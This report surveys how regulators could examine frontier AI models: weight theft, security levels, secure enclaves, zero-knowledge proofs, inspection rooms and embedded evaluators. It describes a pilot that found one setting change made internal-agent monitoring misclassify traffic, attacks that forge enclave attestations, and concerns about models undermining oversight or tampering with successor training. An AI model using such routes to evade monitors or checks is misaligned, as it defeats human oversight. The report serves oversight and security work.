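Outside-the-box access can expose the knowledge needed to build the next model, even though it may involve no contact with the current one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better training methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that rate, a stolen method that cut a rival's computing needs to a third would be worth about a year of progress in training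 methods.

Such a method may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, or someone may see it on a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways for know-how to leak. The experts they consulted rated leaks through people as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers, since employees may reveal know-how at a conference or over dinner.

Their main remedy is compartmentalization, which means letting as few people as possible know the whole of anything important. An investigation can undermine this, because finding out whether a developer has concealed a danger may require an examiner to compare training data, test results and decisions from several teams. The examiner can end up with a fuller picture than most of the staff. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several developers can also pass on know-how unintentionally. Even asking the next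 client why it doesn't filter its data in a certain way may reveal how a competitor does it.

Leaked security plans, such as a network diagram or a list of unfixed flaws, have little value to a competitor's researchers, but they could help a thief reach the model's weights. The developer can still fix the flaws and rearrange the network once it learns of the leak.

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive items on site to only some members of the audit team, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. It also calls for cooling-off periods when people move between auditing and industry. Charnock and colleagues add accounts that expire automatically, escorts, and records of which files a visitor opened. These measures make a leak less likely and easier to trace. A nondisclosure agreement also lets the developer sue whoever breaks it, but a rival that had learned the method would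 still know it.

### Why nobody can take back a copy of the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's servers, so the developer can't close the thief's account or check logs of what the thief does. Running a stolen model is also much easier than building one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organization RAND. The thief needs only the hardware to run the model and a description of its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. The report cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

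Trained refusals would offer little protection against a thief, because fine-tuning can quickly undo them. The thief can also make more copies of the model and pass them on. Leading models have already leaked permanently. RAND cites one from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024, though it counts only one of them as a clear case.

The size of the file containing a model's weights gives the developer some protection. RAND noted that frontier weights can take up terabytes, which makes an unauthorized copy easier to notice or prevent. If a model has a trillion weights and the developer stores each in two bytes, the file is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The time needed to transfer it is the number of bits divided by the speed of the link. Compressing each weight to four bits, as developers often do to run models more cheaply, cuts the file to half a terabyte. The table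 compares both files with a 10-megabyte folder of documents, assuming the thief can use the whole link.

| Speed of the link | Weights, 2 terabytes | Compressed weights, 0.5 terabytes | Documents, 10 megabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days | 80 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours | 0.8 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | Less than 0.1 seconds |
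| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | Less than 0.01 seconds |

A thief with a fast network connection could copy a model's weights in under an hour. If the developer caps total outgoing traffic from the machines storing the weights at one megabit per second, the same theft would take months, and staff would have a good chance of noticing it. The cap barely protects documents, which are much smaller. It also stops helping once an authority demands a copy of the weights, because the developer then has to lift the cap or put the weights on a drive. Two terabytes of weights fit on a pocket-sized drive, and the examiner's network may have no such cap.

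### RAND's security levels

An authority that takes a copy has to protect it at least as well as the developer does, or thieves will simply go to the authority. RAND's report offers a scale for comparing the two. It lists 38 distinct ways to attack the weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. It then defines five security levels by the attackers that each should be able to stop:

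- **SL1:** amateurs
- **SL2:** professional criminals looking for easy targets
- **SL3:** organized cybercrime groups and insiders
- **SL4:** routine operations by the most capable state hackers
- **SL5:** the same states when the theft is a top priority

In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organization FAR.AI, a speaker notes that developers don't publicly state which security level they have reached, and that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops. For the related problem of protecting know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most frontier developers may already meet many of the requirements of the two lowest levels. They expect that a familiar kind of company could reach level three. The top two levels could require isolated buildings, government-style vetting, limits on researchers' travel and perhaps help from the state.

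No company appears to be close to SL5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out what that level would require of a data center, is only in its first revision. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposes a national program to reach SL5, which suggests that developers have not reached it yet.

If a developer is at SL3 and an agency at SL2 takes a copy of the model, a criminal group that couldn't have stolen the model from the developer may be able to steal it from the agency. A copy held by an agency at SL4 would be better protected than the original, but it would still add risk because the original would remain on the developer's servers.

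### The examiner as a target

Hackers have obtained companies' secrets by breaking into regulators rather than the companies themselves. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had accessed documents on the Covid-19 vaccine made by Pfizer and BioNTech. Some of the documents later appeared online. The US Securities and Exchange Commission disclosed in 2017 that hackers had entered its filing system the year before, and it later charged a group with trading on unpublished earnings results from that system.

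Classified networks may not be safe either. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Associated Press, June 2026) reported on tests that Anthropic ran with US agencies. Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this to the head of the NSA, which declined to comment. These were tests rather than real breaches, and agencies can repair the flaws that tests find. But a government that took a copy of a model like Mythos would have to store it on systems that the model may be good at breaking into.

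Unauthorized users had already gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model through weaknesses at two outside companies. Anthropic had restricted the model to a small number of companies because of its hacking ability, but a handful of users in a private online forum got access on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026). The group guessed where the model was located using information that hackers had taken earlier from Mercor, an AI training startup.

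The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks, and The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic found no evidence that its core systems were affected. The users could run the model but had no copy of it, so Anthropic could end their access by closing the route they used. That would not have worked if the contractor had held the weights and the group had copied them.

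### How much risk an examiner adds

Supporters of deeper access can reply that developers already give many people access. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes a security executive, David Lindner, who thought that thousands of people at the 40 or so companies with access to Mythos could probably use it. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that companies routinely share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to attack their systems. On this view, an authority should ask how much risk the examiner adds to the risk the developer already accepts.

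The added risk of theft can depend heavily on whether examiners work on the developer's machines or the authority takes a copy of the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people can reach a developer's weights, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a theft in a given year. The chance of at least one theft that year is then about 9.5%. Adding six examiners who work on the developer's machines under the same rules raises it by about 0.05 percentage points. If the authority instead takes a copy to a site with its own 5% yearly chance of theft, the total rises to about 14%.

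The reply is therefore strong for on-site work but weak for a transferred copy, which adds a new building, network and set of suppliers to secure. It is also weaker for know-how than for weights, because an examiner may see information that the developer keeps separate among its own staff, and may work for a competitor next. A developer can also choose its suppliers and drop a careless one, but it can't do either with an authority acting under a legal order. If the authority collects copies from several developers, a thief could steal them all in a single break-in.

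## Can investigators examine a model without taking a copy?

Investigators can run most of the useful tests through a structured interface or a secure enclave, without holding the model's weights. A developer can also prove mathematically that an answer came from a particular model. Investigators still have to visit the developer for records and interviews. These methods differ in whom each side has to trust, which matters more when the developer is under suspicion than when it has volunteered.

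### Sending the analysis to the model

Researchers who study a model's internals usually download it and insert their own code between its layers. With a structured interface, they send the code to the model instead. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe a working version for open models. NNsight is the software that the examiner uses, and NDIF is the service that hosts the models. An analysis takes four steps:

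1. The examiner writes ordinary analysis code that names the layers to read or change.
2. NNsight converts the code into a graph, a list of operations and the points where each one attaches to the model.
3. The service receives the graph and inserts the operations into the model's own calculation.
4. The service runs the model and returns only the values that the examiner marked for saving.

In one demonstration, a few lines of code set three neurons in a Llama model to a high value while the model completes the phrase "The truth is the". This makes the model reverse its meaning and produce, for example, "lie" instead of "truth". Examiners can use the same method to compute gradients and fine-tune the model, all without downloading the weights.

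Size is no longer the main obstacle. NDIF can host the version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights. *vLLM-Lens*, a tool released through a UK government repository, works on even larger models. Its developers ran three lie-detection classifiers over 371 transcripts on Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights, in 4 minutes and 26 seconds on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. But anyone can download these models' weights, so neither NDIF nor *vLLM-Lens* had to keep them secret.

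The developer of a closed model has to filter the data it returns to examiners. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each outputs 10,000 two-byte numbers per token. A 1,000-token transcript then produces 2 gigabytes of activations. If the developer's server runs the examiner's classifier on them and returns only a two-byte score per token, the examiner receives 2 kilobytes. This protects the model much better than returning all the activations, but an examiner who sees a strange score has to ask for the activations behind it.

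*Structured Access for Third Party Research*, an early proposal, lists functions that such an interface could offer, including next-word scores, gradients, activation editing and several kinds of fine-tuning. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators don't need it. An authority could put this rule in an order without knowing in advance which tools the developer has.

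The developer runs everything, which is the weak point. It sees each analysis and could run it on a safer model or change the results before returning them. An examiner who doubts the developer's honesty needs a way to check what the server did.

### A secret test on secret weights

A secure enclave offers such a check. The chip's maker builds a secret into each chip, from which the chip derives a private signing key. While the enclave runs, the chip encrypts everything it holds in memory, so the company that owns the computer can't read it. With this key, the chip also signs an attestation, which is a statement of which software is running.

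An attestation relies on hashes, which are short strings computed from files. Changing even one character of a file changes its hash. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next, and the chip signs the list of hashes. If the source code is public and always compiles to the same file, anyone can rebuild the software and check that its hashes match the signed ones.

Suppose that a regulator suspects an unreleased model of being a capable hacker. The regulator has 400 secret test problems with answers that software can score, and the developer refuses to hand over the weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out a procedure that the two sides could follow:

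1. They agree on what will come out. Here it is one number, the count of problems solved, and both sides will receive it.
2. The developer supplies a mock model that accepts the same inputs as the real one but has none of its weights. The regulator uses it to write and debug the test code.
3. One side rents the enclave and starts the agreed software. The renter can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
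4. Each side sends the enclave a fresh random number and asks for an attestation. The signed reply includes that number, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one. Each side compares the hashes with the ones it expects, and stops if any differ.
5. Each side reviews and approves the other's code. A developer may hide some lines if a tool confirms that they call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
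6. The developer encrypts the weights and the regulator encrypts the problems, so that only this enclave can open them. The enclave decrypts both inside its protected memory.
7. The model attempts the problems, the test code scores them, and the enclave releases the result, say 312 out of 400. It then shuts down and destroys the keys to its memory.

The regulator can't extract the model through the score, because a whole number from 0 to 400 carries at most log₂(401), or about 8.6, bits of information, while a 2-terabyte model holds 16 trillion bits. Full transcripts would carry far more information than the score, but they would also give the regulator far more to check, so the two sides will probably argue most about step 1.

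If the score were suspiciously low, say 3 out of 400, the regulator would need new code and a new round of approvals to find out why.

### Pilots, costs and the largest models

OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for these arrangements, tried an early version in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the test used GPT-2, a small public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset instead of real secrets. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that was machine time. Charnock and colleagues cite the need to have all parties online at once as one reason enclaves are still burdensome to use.

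In August 2026, Google announced the first test in which both the developer and the evaluators had real secrets to protect. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) present it in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* as a way to keep test questions from reaching models in advance. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased questions from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own set. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers, so they received more than a score.

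The pilot fell short of the ideal procedure, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge. Google's software included proprietary parts that the team could not open to inspection or restrict to approved functions. Outsiders could not rebuild the exact operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement.

Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave's guarantees hold unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude, and in this pilot the developer was also the cloud provider. That may be good enough for a voluntary test, but a regulator who suspects a developer of cheating should insist on an independent cloud provider and choose who verifies the attestation. The regulator should also insist on readable code, because a valid hash proves only that the same software is running and can't be used to tell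 what it does. *OpenPcc* (2026) criticizes Google's Private AI Compute, an enclave service for customers, because its closed software makes its privacy promises difficult to verify.

Computing costs have fallen quickly. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, ran a compressed Llama model with 8 billion weights in an enclave on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an unprotected graphics chip, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. That is about 48 times as much. (The paper's introduction gives a figure of 21.7, but its own prices show that this compares an ordinary processor without an enclave to a graphics chip.)

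Newer graphics chips have their own enclaves, which are much faster. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) reports a 4% to 8% loss of speed on Nvidia's H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares speeds on a single machine with the protection on and off. A model with 229 billion weights lost about 1.5% of its speed on four chips and 3% on eight, because the chips have to encrypt what they send each other. With badly configured software, losses reached 30% to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in the technology, and they tested its speed but not its security.

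The largest clear example by late 2026 is Phala's commercial service, which runs Kimi K2.6 in a graphics-chip enclave. The model has a trillion weights, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026). Phala's *Kimi K2.6* lists prices of $1.09 per million input tokens and $4.60 per million output tokens. If each of the regulator's 400 problems took 1,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens, the whole test would cost about $8, far less than lawyers and code reviewers.

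But running an open model for customers is easier than examining a closed one. The Gemini pilot used a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 40 billion weights at two bytes each. Nobody appears to have completed a double-blind test of a developer's largest model.

### Attacks on enclaves, and who should house the machine

Researchers have broken enclaves many times. Schnabl and colleagues mention side channels, which reveal secrets through signs such as timing; active attacks on a running enclave; and memory aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same memory. In December 2024, a team published an aliasing attack called BadRAM that needed about $10 of equipment. AMD, which made the affected processors, issued firmware updates against it.

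Physical attacks are harder to fix. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to monitor the traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted keys that Intel machines use to sign attestations, and showed that an attacker could also use such keys to bypass the protection on Nvidia's chips. Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves aren't designed to stop attackers who have physical access to the memory, and AMD did not plan a fix.

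An attacker with a stolen signing key can make an unprotected computer look like a genuine enclave. If the developer houses the machine, the developer could use this trick to read the regulator's questions or report the score of a less dangerous model. If the regulator houses it, a dishonest official could use the trick to steal the weights. So neither side should have sole access to the machine. They could use a third party's data center, inspect and seal the machine together, and record the identity of its chip so that a key stolen from another machine would not work.

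Enclaves still provide protection under those conditions, because a remote hacker, or an administrator who can't touch the hardware, still has to get past the encryption. The attestation also includes the chip's firmware version, so each side can reject a machine that lacks the latest fixes.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several makers, so that people can choose which attestation to trust. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely. Suppose an attacker has an independent 2% chance of breaking each of three enclaves. The chance of forging all three results is 0.0008%, but the chance that at least one enclave leaks its secrets is about 6%. A regulator who mainly fears a false result might accept the higher risk of a leak, but the developer probably wouldn't.

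### Proving a result without showing the weights

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the need to trust a chip. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that hides the weights but ties the developer to them. The examiner then sends an input *x*. The developer runs the model and returns the output *y*, along with a proof of this statement:

there are weights **W** such that commitment(**W**) = *c* and model(**W**, *x*) = *y*

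Here *c* is the published commitment. The examiner can check the proof without learning **W**. Many such systems turn the model's calculation into equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so a false equation will almost certainly fail when the examiner tests it at a random point from an enormous range.

Making the proof is slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an existing system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a Llama model with 7 billion weights and 2.36 seconds to check the proof. At that rate, 1,000 runs would take four and a half days to prove and 39 minutes to check. The paper's own method is a kind of spot check, in which the developer reveals the activations and weights along a path through the network. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds,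 but every check exposes some of the weights, so a developer would want to limit how many an examiner could make.

Other systems aim to handle larger models. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, so that many machines can work in parallel. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a framework that supports DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. The framework keeps the size of the proof and the time to check it constant, which helps the examiner but doesn't speed up the developer's part of the work.

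These proofs are also less useful for secret tests, because the developer normally has to see *x* to run the model. They are better suited to showing that a published score or a disputed answer came from the model the developer committed to. For secret questions, *OTRO* (2026) describes enclaves as the most practical option, because methods that compute directly on encrypted data are too slow for interactive use.

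### Checking that the examined model is the one in use

Schnabl and colleagues designed their system to prevent a developer from submitting one model for examination and using another. After an audit, the enclave publishes a signed record that links the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the score. When the developer later releases the model to the public, it loads the weights into another enclave, which computes their hash again and stops if it doesn't match the one in the record. Users receive a signed record with each answer, so they can confirm that the answer came from the audited model.

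This works only if the developer serves the model from enclaves. Otherwise, an examiner can send the same inputs to the public model and the examined one and compare their next-word probabilities. Close agreement suggests the models are the same, but the developer could replace the public model the next day.

A hash also can't distinguish a trivial update from an entirely new model. Developers often compress a model before they sell it, which changes the hash and sometimes the behavior. In Schnabl and colleagues' tests, the compressed model in the enclave scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip, though other differences in the setup contributed to the gap. An enclave can compress the model and sign a record linking the two versions. That proves where the compressed version came from, but the examiner still has to find out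 whether it is equally dangerous. The record should also cover filters, system prompts and tools, since a developer can change what the public gets without changing the weights.

All of these checks apply to files the developer supplied. A hash can prove that a regulator searched the uploaded dataset, but not that the developer trained the model on it. A proof of training could show that. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long such proofs would take for models with up to 13 billion weights by timing individual operations on artificial data and adding up the results. Frontier models are much larger. Even a perfect proof for one model would not reveal a second model that the developer never mentioned, or a deleted message.

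To find missing material, investigators have to compare records that different people keep for different reasons. If a developer's machines logged 100 million hours of work and the training runs it disclosed account for only 70 million, the developer should have to explain the other 30 million. *Frontier AI Auditing* says auditors should see records of how computing power was allocated. It defines four levels of assurance, and auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. The two highest levels were not yet feasible in January 2026.

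### What happened in the New York Times inspection

Copyright lawsuits have already given outsiders access to a developer's secret data. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and during the exchange of evidence OpenAI let the newspaper's side search its training data. They searched it on two virtual machines (simulated computers running on a server) that OpenAI provided in a controlled environment on its own systems.

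In a parallel case in California, a group of authors and OpenAI agreed in September 2024 on rules for inspecting the company's training data. OpenAI would put the data on a secured computer without internet access at its San Francisco office. Visitors had to show identification, sign a log and accept a nondisclosure agreement, and could not bring phones, cameras or their own computers into the room. They could take notes but could not copy training data into them, and they needed OpenAI's permission to take notes on a computer. At the end of the day, they would transfer any computer notes to another device under supervision.

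Rules like these do a lot to prevent theft, but they leave the examiner's work on machines the developer controls. In November 2024, lawyers for the Times and the Daily News told the court that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month. They said OpenAI's engineers had erased programs and search results from one of the virtual machines on November 14. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the original folder structure and file names, so the newspapers could not rely on it to trace their articles. They had to redo about a week of work. The lawyers said they had no reason to believe the deletion was intentional. OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the newspapers had requested, and denied that any files were lost.

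An authority could avoid this kind of dispute by keeping an encrypted backup of its results where the developer can't alter it. It could also require both sides to approve any change to the machines, and name a technical expert to settle arguments the same day. A log of every search helps to catch anyone copying the model, but it also shows the developer what the investigators suspect. A neutral party could keep the full log and alert the developer only to signs of copying.

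### Comparing the methods

When a developer is under suspicion, an enclave works well with an inspection room. The enclave keeps the test questions secret, and people in the room can follow up on a strange result by reading records and asking questions. A structured interface is more convenient for work on activations, but the authority has to either trust the developer's servers or run the interface inside an enclave. Proofs are still useful mostly for confirming narrow claims.

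| Method | Cost | Speed | Reach | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interface | The developer has to build and maintain it | Minutes for simple classifiers, even on a trillion weights | Activations, gradients and fine-tuning, as far as the developer allows | The developer sees each analysis and could falsify the result |
| Secure enclave | A few dollars of computing for a small test, plus lawyers and code review | Close to normal once both sides approve the code | Any agreed computation on weights, questions or data | Physical attacks, unreadable code and leaks through the agreed output |
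| Zero-knowledge proof | Heavy computing for the developer, little for the examiner | About six and a half minutes per run with 7 billion weights | Whether a particular model produced a particular result | The developer normally sees the questions |
| Inspection room | Staff, travel and supervision | Days to months | Records, code, datasets and interviews, with room to follow up | Visitors remember secrets, and the developer may withhold records or lose results |

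## Should deep access require suspicion at all?

An authority could keep examiners inside every frontier developer all the time, without needing a reason to suspect any of them. US regulators already do this at nuclear power plants and the largest banks. Sending examiners in only on specific grounds would cost less and expose fewer secrets, but it would miss problems that have no outward signs.

How much a suspicion requirement limits investigators depends on how many hidden problems produce signs that outsiders could notice. If ten serious hidden problems arise and three produce such signs, investigators who need grounds for suspicion can find at most three, even if they never make a mistake. Permanent examiners who catch half of all problems would find five. If eight of the ten showed signs, waiting for grounds could work better, but nobody knows the real proportion for frontier AI.

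### How inspectors work in nuclear plants and banks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two per site. Federal rules have long required the plant's owner to give them an office and the same "immediate unfettered access" that regular employees have, as long as they show identification and follow the safety rules. Staff may not warn each other that an inspector is on the way. The inspectors work for the government, which moves them to another site after several years so they don't get too close to the people they inspect.

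Deep access need not require suspicion. Under a system introduced in 2000, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives every nuclear plant the same baseline inspections and uses what it finds to decide how much further to look. It grades findings from green (minor) to red (serious). A plant with only green findings stays on the baseline program, while worse findings bring extra inspections, which become broader as the problems mount.

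Some people in AI want labs to run like nuclear plants. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left the company and argued for this, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

US federal law lets examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The OCC has kept teams at the largest banks year-round and visited smaller ones periodically. The European Central Bank also sends inspectors into banks, but for a set purpose and length of time. The bank has to give them a lockable office and read-only access to the relevant systems (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). In the US, certain senior examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

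Inspectors can still miss serious problems. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, leaking acid ate a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid. When workers found it in March 2002, only a thin steel lining was holding back the pressurized water. The NRC had inspectors at the plant the whole time. Its staff had suspected cracks in the lid and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until mid-February. The owner later paid $28 million and admitted that employees had given the NRC false information. JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by its London office in 2012 while the OCC had dozens of examiners at the bank.

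### The case for routine access

Charnock, who also led the work on access levels AL1 to AL3, wrote *Embedded Assessments* with colleagues mostly from the research organization GovAI. They want outside evaluators to work continuously inside frontier developers and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The evaluators would have the same access as employees doing similar work, and the developer would have to give a specific reason for any access it refused. They would first examine how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models behave as intended.

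The best evidence for this approach comes from a small pilot in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents. METR found that changing a single software setting caused the company to misclassify an agent's traffic, which made monitoring much less likely. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An authority that needed grounds for suspicion would probably never have looked for it. But this was one pilot at a company that had chosen to host it, so it is weak evidence of how often evaluators would find such flaws elsewhere.

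Routine access could also speed up investigations that do begin with a suspicion. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They couldn't query the model involved or access the relevant infrastructure data directly. They also had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators already inside the company would know the systems and have the legal agreements in place. Those evaluators would still need enough people and permission to use the model.

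Apollo Research worries about risks from internal use, such as a model tampering with the training of its successor, and tests of a finished model come too late for these. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place it runs the model. A company can change those procedures at any time without customers noticing. Apollo Research also argues that outside reviewers of training runs could specialize in detecting scheming and spread the cost of that expertise over several developers, but only if such reviews became normal.

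The four assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*, called AAL-1 to AAL-4, differ in how much auditors have to take on trust:

- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best practice in early 2026. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information, so they depend less on the company's statements and can assess the company as a whole.
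- **AAL-3** and **AAL-4**, the two levels that weren't yet feasible, would take still less on trust.

Brundage et al. recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and neither requires suspicion. But if an authority suspects that a developer is lying, a clean AAL-1 audit should do little to reassure it, because the auditors took much of their information from that developer. Audits also go out of date. The paper recommends stating the conditions under which each finding holds and withdrawing the finding automatically when those conditions change.

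Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require routine access, which developers can now refuse. In a September essay, he proposed that every frontier developer give evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI improving itself, and pacing development.

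### What companies promised and what they allowed

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in that September essay, without waiting for a law or other companies. Sam Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would provide employee-like access too. Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella expressed general support.

Six days later, a group of evaluation organizations published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

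1. Evaluators are independent of the company and control what they write.
2. Each company hosts several evaluation organizations with different expertise.
3. Evaluators can speak directly to the board and publish their findings, subject only to limited and temporary redactions.
4. They have protection from retaliation, including funding that doesn't depend on pleasing the company.
5. They have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

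OpenAI soon published its own terms. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they covered four areas for assessment and seven principles, including time for the company to fix problems before publication.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in some respects. It hosted the March pilot before anyone had made a pledge, and METR's team has had employee-like access since October. But such access doesn't guarantee that the public can check the conclusions, since Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report.

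In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. Their terms differ considerably.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encourages models to undermine oversight, whether they try to, and whether their reasoning would give them away | Six people for four months; Apollo can publish what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
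| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Bad behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

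Transluce can ask for more access during its stay, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends and can ask it to redact non-public information. In return, Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce can't publish results about internal models, which is a serious limit because routine access is supposed to reveal risks that arise before release. The public won't receive the full findings, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will.

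OpenAI says it gives assessors what they need for each evaluation. This includes some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training. Apollo can explain publicly how any redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements because the partners were credible and OpenAI had signed voluntarily. But the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and didn't mention the pledge, which Mowshowitz took as a sign of retreat. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work.

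Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" the company had intended to give (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). The word "initial" suggests that OpenAI might provide more later. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, thought the access offered was too little to assess the claims Apollo was there to check. As of December 5, the two sides were still negotiating.

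### Security and cost

Permanent examiners keep learning new secrets, while an investigator with a specific question can leave once it is answered. Charnock and colleagues reply that working on site is safer than giving sensitive access over the internet. They add that, with strict enough cooling-off periods, an evaluator could be less likely to take know-how to a rival than an employee who can change jobs freely.

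However, cooling-off periods don't help when one organization works for several developers at once. METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. It could send different people to each and keep their notes separate, but it would then need more staff, and its evaluators would find it harder to compare the companies.

Evaluators are already scarce. Keeping six at each of five developers all year would take 30 people, while ten month-long investigations a year, with ten people each, would take the equivalent of about eight people working full time. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that few organizations can do this work, and that those organizations may have to move people away from testing models before release. But they expect the benefits to outweigh the costs, and point out that OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" after the July break-in. Whether avoiding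 such losses would justify the expense of permanent evaluators depends on how many incidents they would prevent, which the pilots can't yet show.

An authority could need fewer staff if it inspected only when inspections are most useful. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, considers outside assessments particularly valuable when a model nears a dangerous level of capability or a developer introduces a new kind of safeguard. Forcing access at those points would not require suspicion, but it could leave long gaps between visits.

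Routine access also creates legal risks for the developer. After a data breach at Capital One, a court ordered the bank to hand over a report by its own security consultant. An evaluator's notes could also end up in court. As Charnock and colleagues point out, if hosting evaluators is voluntary, only the companies that let them in take this risk. That gives even a well-meaning developer a reason to refuse, and is a good argument for applying the same rule to all developers.

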